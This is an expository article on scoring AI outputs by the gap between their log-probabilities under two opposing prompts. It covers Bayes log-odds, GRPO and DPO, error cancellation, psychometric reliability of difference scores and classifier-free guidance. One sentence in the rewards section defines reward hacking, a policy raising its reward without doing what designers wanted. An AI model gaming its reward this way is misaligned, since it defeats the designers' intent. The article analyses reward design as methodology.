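# Reward signals from paired opposing prompts: scoring AI outputs by the gap between desired and undesired conditioning

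## Background: scoring one output under two opposite prompts

A difference score rates an AI system's output by evaluating it twice, once under an instruction that asks for some attribute, such as harmlessness, and once under an instruction that asks for the opposite. The score is the first result minus the second. A response scores high if it fits the harmless instruction much better than the harmful one, and near zero if it fits both about equally well, however well written it is.

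Researchers use this subtraction to steer image generators, choose words during text generation, label training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Its main attraction is that it needs a pair of contrasting prompts instead of human ratings, and often no additional model. Judging whether the resulting number tracks the attribute is harder and takes some knowledge of how language models assign numbers to text.

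### How a language model scores a text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

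A language model can also score an existing text, whoever wrote it. The program feeds in the text and records the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

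Such products shrink very fast. A text of 700 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each comes out around 10 to the power −366, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Logarithms solve this, as Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) note in their lecture slides, because they turn the multiplication into a sum. For a response y to an input x,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

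where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the 700-token text gets a manageable −843, and "all the" gets −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Every further token adds another term that is zero or below, so long texts tend to score lower than short ones whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens is the usual repair.

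A prompt is text placed before the text to be scored. It doesn't change the model's weights. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, it changes the context and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its prediction. Every later probability depends on these, so a text's log-probability depends on the prompt before it. For example, "I can't help with that" is a likely reply from an assistant instructed to be cautious and an unlikely one from an assistant instructed to comply with everything, so the model will usually give the sentence a different log-probability under each prompt.

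The gap between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. A gap of 1 means the text is about 2.7 times as probable under one prompt as under the other, and a gap of 6 means about 400 times. Log-probabilities are more useful here than plain probabilities because a long text has a tiny probability under either prompt, so the difference between the plain probabilities is also tiny, while their ratio stays informative at any length.

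### The common form

Nearly all the methods in this area are versions of one formula. For an output y,

$$D(y) = \text{score}(y \text{ given the positive prompt}) - \text{score}(y \text{ given the negative prompt}).$$

The positive prompt specifies the wanted attribute, and the negative prompt specifies its opposite or absence. The two model runs that produce the scores are called the positive and negative branches. The score is usually a log-probability, but it can also be a rating from a judge model.

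Suppose a model scores two responses, A and B, to the same question, with these log-probabilities:

| Response | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| B | −30 | −31 | 1 |

Response B ranks above A by raw likelihood under both prompts, by 10 under the positive prompt and by 15 under the negative one. But A ranks higher by the difference between the two prompts, 6 against 1. Response B might be a stock pleasantry, which would be probable under both prompts and therefore uninformative about either. Response A is a less common text, but it is about 400 times more probable under the positive prompt than under the negative one, while B is less than 3 times more probable.

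Averaging over tokens would have given a different result. If both responses are twenty tokens long, the averages under the positive prompt are −2 for A and −1.5 for B, so B still scores higher. Averaging adjusts for length but not for other things that affect log-probability, such as familiar phrasing.

The example also has a less comfortable side. A model running under the positive prompt is about 22,000 times more likely to write B than A. The difference score therefore does not pick the response that a well-instructed model would typically give. It picks the one that sets the well-instructed model apart from the badly instructed one, which is a different property and not always the one a designer wants. (The difference has a probabilistic reading too: *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) treats a gap of this kind as pointwise mutual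 information, a measure of how strongly two things go together.)

Raw likelihood is a sensible score in some settings. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies training in which the model writes out its reasoning and then earns a reward equal to the log-probability of a reference answer, either in total or per token. The designer already knows that the reference answer is right, so the reward only has to measure how well the reasoning leads to it. Without a reference answer, rewarding likelihood mostly rewards probable text. The subtraction is meant to extract a more specific signal from the same likelihoods.

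### Rewards, rollouts and preferences

Many of the methods use the difference score in training, whose vocabulary comes largely from reinforcement learning. The definitions here follow the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy. For language models, an episode is usually one prompt and one completion, while in games or robotics a rollout can be a long sequence of actions.

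A *reward* is a number that rates a rollout. It can come from a model trained on human preferences, a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a difference score. *Reward hacking* is a failure in which the policy learns to raise this number without doing what the designers wanted.

The *advantage* is how much better a rollout did than the average for its prompt. The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

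*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares their rewards. It computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore does not need the extra network that the older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains to predict rewards. However, the signal is coarse, because in long reasoning problems a single outcome has to account for thousands of intermediate tokens, as Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLCSD*.

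If A and B are the two rollouts in a GRPO group, the choice of score determines which one the policy learns to produce more often. With difference scores of 6 for A and 1 for B, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. With raw log-probabilities of −40 for A and −30 for B, the signs flip and the policy learns to produce B more often.

A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before training. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a coefficient β sets its strength. The penalty is a common safeguard against over-optimizing an imperfect reward, though Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models now turn it off.

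Training can also start from comparisons instead of scores. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People or models can supply the marks. The classic pipeline fits a reward model to many such pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), published in 2023, skips the separate reward model. For each response, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, given the same prompt, and trains the policy to make this difference larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the quantity out token by token. This quantity resembles a difference score, which also subtracts two log-probabilities of the same text but computes both with the same model under different prompts.

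A *model-based judge* is a language model prompted to evaluate outputs. The usual prompt contains a question, two answers and a request for a written verdict. Lambert reprints the prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. These features may well bias a judge, and instructing it to ignore them does not guarantee that it will.

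### Three procedures that look alike

The literature uses the word "contrastive" loosely, and it covers procedures that share little beyond having two of something.

A difference score is the gap between one output's scores under two opposite prompts. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whole responses. Its positive prompt for harmlessness describes an AI that must "follow strict ethical guidelines and safety protocols", and its negative prompt describes one that can "generate any kind of content". The model computes the log-probability of a finished response under each prompt and takes the difference, so no judge has to write a verdict. To compare two responses, the method subtracts one difference from the other. If A's difference is 6 and B's is 1, the result is 5 in favour of A.

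Two opposite prompts can also produce two outputs, one from each prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) puts a short description before the assistant's turn, with the word "harmless" in one version and "harmful" in the other, and has the model answer under each. It then marks the answer from the positive prompt as chosen. The label depends only on which prompt produced the answer, so no output is scored at this stage. The resulting preference pairs can be used to train a reward model.

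Finally, a method can compare two outputs under one prompt. A model answers the same question twice, and a judge, which may be the same model, decides which answer is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) ordinarily works this way. Without opposing instructions, there is no negative branch to subtract, so the procedure is relevant here only as a competing method. Yang and colleagues argue that its signal is weak because two answers to an identical prompt are often of nearly the same quality, and the label may then be little more than noise.

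The same system can use opposing prompts to both generate and score responses. Liu and colleagues generate pairs the way Yang and colleagues do, then rescore each response under both prompts, reasoning that random sampling sometimes makes the "positive" response the worse one.

### Where the subtraction takes place

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a score, and the difference can be taken at several points in a model. Taken between predictions, before any output exists, it changes which token or image the model produces. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely, works this way. The difference can also be taken deeper in the model, between activations. Averaged over runs on opposing examples, it gives a direction that engineers can add to the activations or remove from them.

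The log-probabilities of a finished output under the two prompts can be subtracted over the whole text or token by token. Pan and colleagues subtract token by token, with an unusual pair of prompts. One includes a correct solution to the problem, and the other includes a wrong solution that is also labeled correct. *TILT* (2026) does something similar for images. It rewards an image that the full prompt explains better than any single concept from that prompt does, so if the prompt requests two objects, an image that one of them alone explains receives little reward. The undesired prompt here is an incomplete version of the request rather than its opposite. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a judge can rate the output against two opposite descriptions, and the ratings can replace the probabilities in the formula.

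All of these are intended to make the evaluator's errors cancel. Suppose a judge adds two points for length. If it adds them under both prompts, the error is a shared bias, and subtraction removes it. If it adds them only when the prompt asks for helpfulness, because it mistakes length for help, the error is contrast-aligned, and both points remain in the difference, where they look exactly like the attribute.

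The wording of the prompts affects which of the two occurs. Yang and colleagues recommend making the prompts as similar as possible apart from the attribute, to avoid introducing unrelated differences. Pan and colleagues use a byte-identical template, but still expect the unwanted shift in style to cancel only partially. The harmlessness prompts of Liu and colleagues share little beyond their first few words, so a response that talks about guidelines and protocols could gain probability under the positive prompt by echoing its vocabulary, whether or not its advice is safe.

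## What the difference measures and which errors cancel

### The difference as log-odds

Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to decide whether a model gets the positive or the negative prompt, then shows a colleague only the text it writes. The difference score is exactly the evidence that the text gives the colleague about which prompt the model had.

To see why, write π(y|x,+) for the probability of output y when the model has the request x and the positive prompt, and P(+|x) for the probability of the positive prompt before anyone reads the output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the positive prompt after reading y is

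$$P(+ \mid x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x, +)\, P(+ \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

The negative prompt has the same formula with a minus in place of each plus. Dividing the first by the second removes P(y|x). Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, +) - \log \pi(y \mid x, -) = \log \frac{P(+ \mid x, y)}{P(- \mid x, y)} - \log \frac{P(+ \mid x)}{P(- \mid x)}.$$

The left side is the difference score. The first term on the right is the log-odds, after reading y, that y came from the positive prompt. (Odds are the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%.) The last term is the log-odds before reading y. It depends only on the request, and with a fair coin it is zero.

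If a fair coin chooses the prompt, the difference scores of 6 and 1 for responses A and B in the earlier example mean there is a 99.8% probability that A came from the positive prompt and a 73% probability that B did. If the experimenter uses the positive prompt only one time in ten, the last term is −2.2 and the probabilities fall to 98% and 23%, but A still ranks above B. A term that depends only on the request shifts every response to that request equally. It matters when comparing responses to different requests, because the same difference score can then correspond to different odds.

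The model can therefore act as a classifier without having been trained as one. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation. Its "correct" condition is the plain question, and its "incorrect" condition adds a request for a wrong answer.

### Token by token

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the difference score is a sum too:

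$$D(y) = \sum_t d_t, \qquad d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, +, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, -, y_{<t}).$$

Each d_t is the change in the log-odds when the reader sees one more token. Take the earlier example of "I can't help with that", scored under the cautious prompt and the compliant one. Treating each word as a token and starting from a fair coin, the numbers might be:

| Token | Difference | Log-odds so far |
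|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| can't | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| help | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| with | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| that | 0.1 | 3.7 |

Nearly all the credit goes to "can't", the first word that indicates which prompt was used. The words after it are just as much a part of the refusal, but once "can't" appears, they are likely under either prompt. A token's difference measures how much it adds to the evidence from earlier tokens, not how important it is to the response.

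Small differences between tokens also add up. If the positive prompt makes a model slightly more formal and each token of a 500-token reply gains 0.02, the total is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, which is far more than the refusal's score. Averaging over tokens brings the formal reply's score down to 0.02, but it also reduces the effect of any single decisive word in a long reply.

### From the prompt to the attribute

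So far, the algebra shows only that the score is evidence of which prompt produced a text. It holds for any two distributions over texts, including those from a pair of prompts that ask for French and German. Reading the score as evidence of harmlessness also requires assuming that both prompts condition one coherent joint model of texts and attributes. The positive branch would then sample from the model's answers to the bare request with the harmful ones removed and the relative proportions of the rest unchanged. The negative branch would sample from the harmful answers in the same way.

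If this assumption holds, the probability of a text given the bare request is a weighted average of its probabilities in the two branches, so it must lie between them. Anyone with access to the probabilities can check this. Both harmlessness prompts that Liu and colleagues use start with "As an AI". A reply that starts the same way could easily be more probable under both prompts than under the bare request alone, and a filter cannot produce that result.

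The assumption is more plausible for a base model, which has only learned to continue documents. For such a model, a prompt works roughly like selecting the documents that contain that opening. Developers train instruction-tuned models to treat a prompt as an order, and an order to be harmful may well produce a refusal. The refusal is harmless, but it loses points because it is now highly probable under the negative prompt. Or the model may write like a film villain, in which case ordinary careless advice is improbable under both prompts and barely affects the difference. An empty prompt, the obvious neutral baseline, is also a poor fit because, as Li and colleagues note, instruction-tuned models always expect a prompt.

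Liu and colleagues write that it is hard to explain directly why their score works, because the relation between the two conditional probabilities is hard to model. They instead hypothesize that a token which improves a response on some attribute is more probable under the positive prompt, and that for every attribute there is some pair of prompts for which the two kinds of preference match exactly. Even if the hypothesis is true, a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular pair has this property.

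Mathematics allows a more direct test because the attribute is a correct final answer, which a program can check. In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare an ideal positive branch, conditioned on eventual success, with an unconditioned one. By Bayes' rule, each token's difference is then log g − log Z, where g is the chance that the model finishes correctly after choosing that token and Z is the average of that chance over all possible tokens. Since no one can condition on success directly, they show the model a reference solution and ask it to work from that.

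To test the substitute, Xu and colleagues took solutions by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, found the first token whose difference passed a chosen threshold, and had the model finish the problem 16 times from there. Accuracy dropped from 57% at a probability ratio of 1 to about 48% at a ratio of 0.1. For tokens that the reference solution made more probable, accuracy stayed near the baseline. They consider this natural because the model's own ability limits how much a good token can help.

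The negative half goes in the right direction, but the drop in success is much smaller than the ratio implies. Z cannot exceed 1, so if the true ratio were 0.1, the model would succeed at most one time in ten after such a token, but it succeeded nearly half the time. Many of these tokens presumably lost probability because the reference solution took another route or used other words, not because they were mistakes.

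### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

A simple error model makes it possible to say which mistakes the subtraction removes. Suppose each branch's score is the sum of a signal a, a bias b and some noise e:

$$s_+ = a_+ + b_+ + e_+, \qquad s_- = a_- + b_- + e_-,$$

$$D = (a_+ - a_-) + (b_+ - b_-) + (e_+ - e_-).$$

The following table breaks down the scores that an imaginary judge gives one response under a harmless and a harmful description, leaving the noise aside:

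| Component | Positive branch | Negative branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Factual accuracy | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bonus for length | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bonus for familiar phrasing | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Echo of the positive prompt's wording | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The length bonus is a shared bias, so subtraction cancels it. The bonus for familiar phrasing is unequal between the two branches, so half a point remains. Echoing the prompt's wording is a contrast-aligned error. It raises the score by 1 point in the positive branch and lowers it by 1 point in the negative branch, so it adds 2 points to the difference.

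The subtraction removes accuracy as completely as it removes the length bonus. Accuracy is a real virtue of the response and the length bonus is a bias, but both cancel because they appear equally in the two branches. As a result, errors make up the same share of the difference as of the positive branch, with the three errors accounting for 2.5 of 6.5 points in the difference and 5 of 13 in the positive branch. Losing accuracy doesn't matter to a designer who wants only harmlessness, but one who wants good answers needs to measure accuracy some other way.

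To cancel, a bias must also add the same amount to both scores on the scale where they are subtracted. Something that doubles a text's probability under both prompts adds 0.69 to both log-probabilities, so it cancels. A judge's bias may not cancel on a ten-point scale, because scores can't go above 10. If the response deserves 9 under one description and 4 under the other, a two-point bonus under both raises the scores to 10 and 6, so the difference falls from 5 to 4.

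An error closely related to the contrast-aligned error occurs in research on human change. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, criticises measuring people before and after a treatment and subtracting the scores. The treatment may change how people understand the questionnaire, for example by changing what they consider severe pain. The difference then combines real change with change in how people interpret the questions, and two measurements alone cannot separate them. Opposing prompts can cause the same problem, because the prompt meant to change the question also changes the evaluator.

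### Two early uses in language models

Researchers were already subtracting a baseline from language-model scores in 2021, usually with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their baseline prompt was neutral rather than opposing, so the experiments show fairly cleanly what cancels.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a new case. Accuracy depended heavily on incidental features of the prompt. On film-review sentiment, reordering the same four examples could raise the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to biases towards answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near its end, and words common in the training data. In one task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

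Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures these biases by running the prompt with a contentless input. With two solved reviews in the prompt and "N/A" in place of the new review, GPT-3 should have given each label 50%, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the contentless one, which is equivalent to subtracting log-probabilities. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive", the calibrated values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the verdict changes to "Negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three contentless inputs: "N/A", a mask token and an empty string.

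The gains were large where the bias was large. Without solved examples, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. With eight examples on film reviews, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. The method works because the biases mostly push all predictions in one direction. For one sentiment prompt, just moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. A bias that varies from input to input would not cancel this way.

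The choice of baseline also affected accuracy. On film reviews with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the contentless input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) later reported mixed results with the open model BLOOM. With four examples, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered accuracy on one dataset from 72.2% to 70.4%.

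Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, addressed a different shared bias. A common approach to multiple-choice tests was to pick the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the best option is "Whirlpool bath". But a language model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so much of the probability for this idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option. This *surface form competition* between different wordings of one answer penalises right answers that have common synonyms or unusual phrasing.

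Their score subtracts the log-probability that the option has after a short generic string:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}).$$

For the opening "The bar closed because", the generic string is "because". An option gains points if the question makes it more likely than such an option usually is, so a rare phrase is no longer penalized for being rare. Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with raw probability and with the average log-probability per token on 16 test sets. With the largest GPT-3, this score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of them. On the science test OpenBookQA, accuracy was 33.2% with raw probability, 43.8% with averaging and 58.0% with this score.

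To try to isolate the cause, they also swapped the two halves of each question in a cause-and-effect set, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option instead of scoring the options themselves. With only one string to score, different wordings no longer compete for probability. In one example, the log-probability before the swap was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and −20 for the equally good "it was 3:30AM". After the swap, the fixed sentence scored about −12 with either option. However, the swap improved the accuracy of raw probability for only four of the eight models, by at most 4 points, and lowered it by 1.6 points for the largest. Surface form competition explains some of the benefit, but the swap doesn't show that it explains most of it.

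The failures fit the error model well, since the subtraction removes the effect of familiar phrasing whether it hurts accuracy or helps it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% with averaging, 57.6% with raw probability and 53.5% with the subtraction. The wrong endings there are often strange even without the passage, so subtracting an ending's standalone plausibility discards a good part of the signal. On the easier half of the science test ARC, where correct answers tend to be stock phrases, accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 63.3%.

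### Noise from two branches

Psychologists have long used a version of opposing prompts on people. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. A *balanced scale* counters this with equal numbers of items worded in opposite directions, such as "I enjoy meeting strangers" and "I avoid meeting strangers". The score is the answers to the first kind minus the answers to the second. Someone whose accurate answers are 4 and 2 out of 5 gets a difference of 2. If a tendency to agree raises both answers by one point, they become 5 and 3, and the difference is still 2.

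Each item also has its own noise, which does not cancel, and reversed items can have more of it. *Chop and Change* compares answers from 620 people who completed a questionnaire about their remaining future twice, about 18 months apart. The ordinary items had an average correlation of 0.49 between the two occasions, and the reverse-worded items were significantly less consistent. A model may also respond less consistently to a negated or unusual instruction, which would make the negative branch noisier than the positive one.

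If the noise in the two branches has standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋ and correlation ρ, the noise in the difference has variance

$$\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_+\sigma_-.$$

Noise that moves both scores together mostly cancels. Independent noise adds up, since two errors in opposite directions make the gap wider and subtraction cannot make them disappear. The next table assumes a noise variance of 1 in each branch. It also shows what happens after multiplication by a guidance weight of 3, and after adding the weighted difference back to the positive branch, as guidance methods do:

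| ρ | Difference | 3 × difference | Positive branch + 3 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 25 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 27 | 37 |

With equal variances, the difference is less noisy than a single branch only if ρ is above 0.5. If the negative branch is noisier than the positive one, ρ must be higher for the difference to be less noisy than the positive branch alone. For example, if the negative branch's standard deviation is three times the positive branch's, then even with ρ = 0.8 the variance of the difference is 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2 times that of the positive branch.

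A guidance weight w multiplies the variance of the difference by w². It also multiplies the signal by w, so ranking responses by the difference alone gives the same order. The added variance does harm when a program adds the weighted difference to another term. The general formula for the last column is (1+w)²σ₊² + w²σ₋² − 2w(1+w)ρσ₊σ₋. With w = 3 and independent noise of equal variance in both branches, the result has 25 times the variance of the positive branch alone.

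The source of noise depends on the evaluator. A judge that samples its verdicts in two separate calls adds nearly independent randomness to each. A log-probability has no such randomness, because the same model, text and prompt give the same number every time apart from rounding. Its noise comes from the wording of the prompts, since "harmless" could just as well have been "safe". If both prompts share a template, changing the template probably moves both scores in similar ways, but subtracting one score from the other doesn't necessarily make the outcome steadier. Holtzman and colleagues repeated a sentiment test with 15 templates. On the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 15.7 points with raw probability and 14.0 with the subtraction. On the 2.7-billion-parameter version, it rose from 9.0 to 15.7, while average accuracy improved from 56.1% to 66.2%. Part of the increase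 in standard deviation is unsurprising, because raw accuracy was close to guessing and had little room to vary downwards.

### The reliability of a difference

In psychometrics, the *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between the people measured, with error making up the rest. At 1, the score ranks people perfectly by their true values. At 0, the ranking is random. For two scores x and y with equal variances and uncorrelated errors, the reliability of their difference is

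$$r_D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{xx} + r_{yy}) - r_{xy}}{1 - r_{xy}},$$

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two scores and r_xy is the correlation between them. Two respectable scores can make a poor difference. If both have reliability 0.8 and they correlate at 0.7, then r_D = (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33.

The variances explain the drop. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is true and 0.2 is error. The scores correlate at 0.7 because they share true variance, which subtraction removes, so their difference has a variance of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. The errors are uncorrelated, so they contribute 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of that, leaving 0.2 for true differences. *Critique of Difference Scores* works through the extreme case, in which both scores measure exactly the same thing and their difference is all noise.

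Measured reliabilities of difference scores are often this low. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students twice, three weeks apart, on standard laboratory tasks. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow between distracting symbols, and the usual score is how much slower they are when the neighbouring arrows point the other way. In the first study, the two reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but their difference had a reliability of 0.40. In a task about the mental link between numbers and space, the reaction times had reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.74, and their difference had 0.22. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* examined the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. The difference scores had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25, although their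 components had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93.

The flanker and Stroop effects are among the easiest in psychology to reproduce, because nearly everyone is slower in the harder condition. But people differ too little in how much slower they are for the effect to distinguish them reliably. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, warn that such a task can look effective and still be poorly suited to prediction. Validating a prompt pair by showing that harmless texts score higher than harmful ones on average can mislead in the same way, because a training reward has to rank several responses to one request, and those may all be fairly harmless. If the scores in a group differ only by noise, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales that noise up to advantages of ordinary size.

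Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that the textbook formula for the reliability of difference scores assumes the worst case. When two scores are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if they also have equal spread, and it becomes more reliable as the spreads move apart. In one task studied by Hedge and colleagues, people made few errors in the easy condition and the number varied little between people, so the difference mostly reflected the hard condition. Its reliability was 0.82, against 0.56 and 0.80 for the parts. With opposing prompts, a negative branch that hardly varies can make the difference more reliable in the same way, but it also cancels little bias.

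The assumption of uncorrelated errors is also doubtful. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* points out that this assumption does not follow from the other axioms of test theory, and Williams and Zimmerman show that the formula understates reliability when errors are positively correlated. In the worked example, an error correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance of the difference from 0.4 to 0.2. The total variance stays at 0.6, so reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.67. Errors are probably positively correlated when two prompts share a template and the same model scores the same text under both.

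Mohiyeddini accepts that differences are not unreliable by mathematical necessity, but maintains that careful repeated measurement tends to make them unreliable because it produces two good instruments that correlate almost as highly as their reliabilities allow. Log-probabilities under two prompts seem to fit this description. Length and phrasing dominate both, so their correlation may be 0.98. Even if each has a reliability of 0.99, the difference then has a reliability of only 0.5. The difference could be more reliable if a judge rated "how harmless" and "how harmful" separately, since those ratings ought to be negatively correlated. If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is −0.5, the difference has a reliability of 0.87, higher than that of either rating.

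According to *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025), the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for a reliability figure whenever testers interpret a difference and act on it. A designer could roughly estimate reliability for a prompt pair by scoring the same few hundred responses with two paraphrases of the pair and correlating the two sets of scores, preferably among responses to the same request.

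High reliability would not rule out bias, because all reproducible variance counts as true variance, even when it comes from an error. A contrast-aligned error, such as a length bonus that appears only under the helpful description, will probably appear with both paraphrases and raise the measured reliability. Raw log-probability is about as reproducible as a score can be, yet much of its variance comes from the length of the text.

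## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Image generators made the subtraction common. Their two branches make competing predictions at every step of generation, rather than rating a finished picture, and the program amplifies the difference between those predictions.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image, at levels from barely visible to total, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this for about twenty to a thousand steps. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail. The network also receives a class label or text prompt at each step, which guides the result. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes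 the procedure as simulating a random process backwards in time, from noise to data.

The predicted noise also carries information about probability. For a noisy image z at noise level σ,

$$\epsilon(z) \approx -\sigma \nabla_z \log p(z),$$

where p(z) is the probability density of noisy images and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which small changes to z raise log p(z) fastest. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the image towards more probable ones. The difference between two noise predictions is, in the same way, the gradient of a difference between two log-probabilities.

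### Two predictions and a weight

An earlier method, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier on noisy images and adjusted each image to raise the classifier's probability for the desired label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to remove the classifier because it complicates training and because following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to fool a classifier. The usual measures of image quality also rely on a classifier, so classifier guidance could have scored well by fooling that classifier.

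Their method hides the label from the network in, say, 10% or 20% of training examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with a label and without. Each generation step then runs the network twice and combines the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z, c) = \epsilon(z, c) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)].$$

The positive branch has the label or prompt c, the negative branch has an empty one, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the negative branch drops out. (Much software reports 1 + w instead. The weights below all follow the formula above.)

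By the Bayes derivation used earlier for text, the bracket equals −σ times the gradient of log p(c|z), so the two predictions together act as an implicit classifier that nobody trained as one. At each noise level, the guided prediction points uphill on

$$p(z \mid c)\,p(c \mid z)^w \;\propto\; p(z \mid c)^{1+w}\,p(z)^{-w},$$

often called the tilted distribution. It favours images that fit the prompt and that also leave little doubt about what the prompt was.

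This interpretation assumes exact predictions. A network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function, and Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two of them is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The method still spread, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that use it.

### What a high weight does

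Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each of many weights with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used two measures. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and a set that lacks variety does badly. Inception score is high when a classifier confidently recognises each image and the set as a whole covers many classes. At a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels and 256 steps, they found:

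| Guidance weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both FID and Inception score. With more guidance, the Inception score keeps rising but the FID gets worse, and at a weight of 4 the FID is three times worse than without guidance. The Inception score is less informative because it rewards images that a classifier can label easily, which is roughly what the formula maximises.

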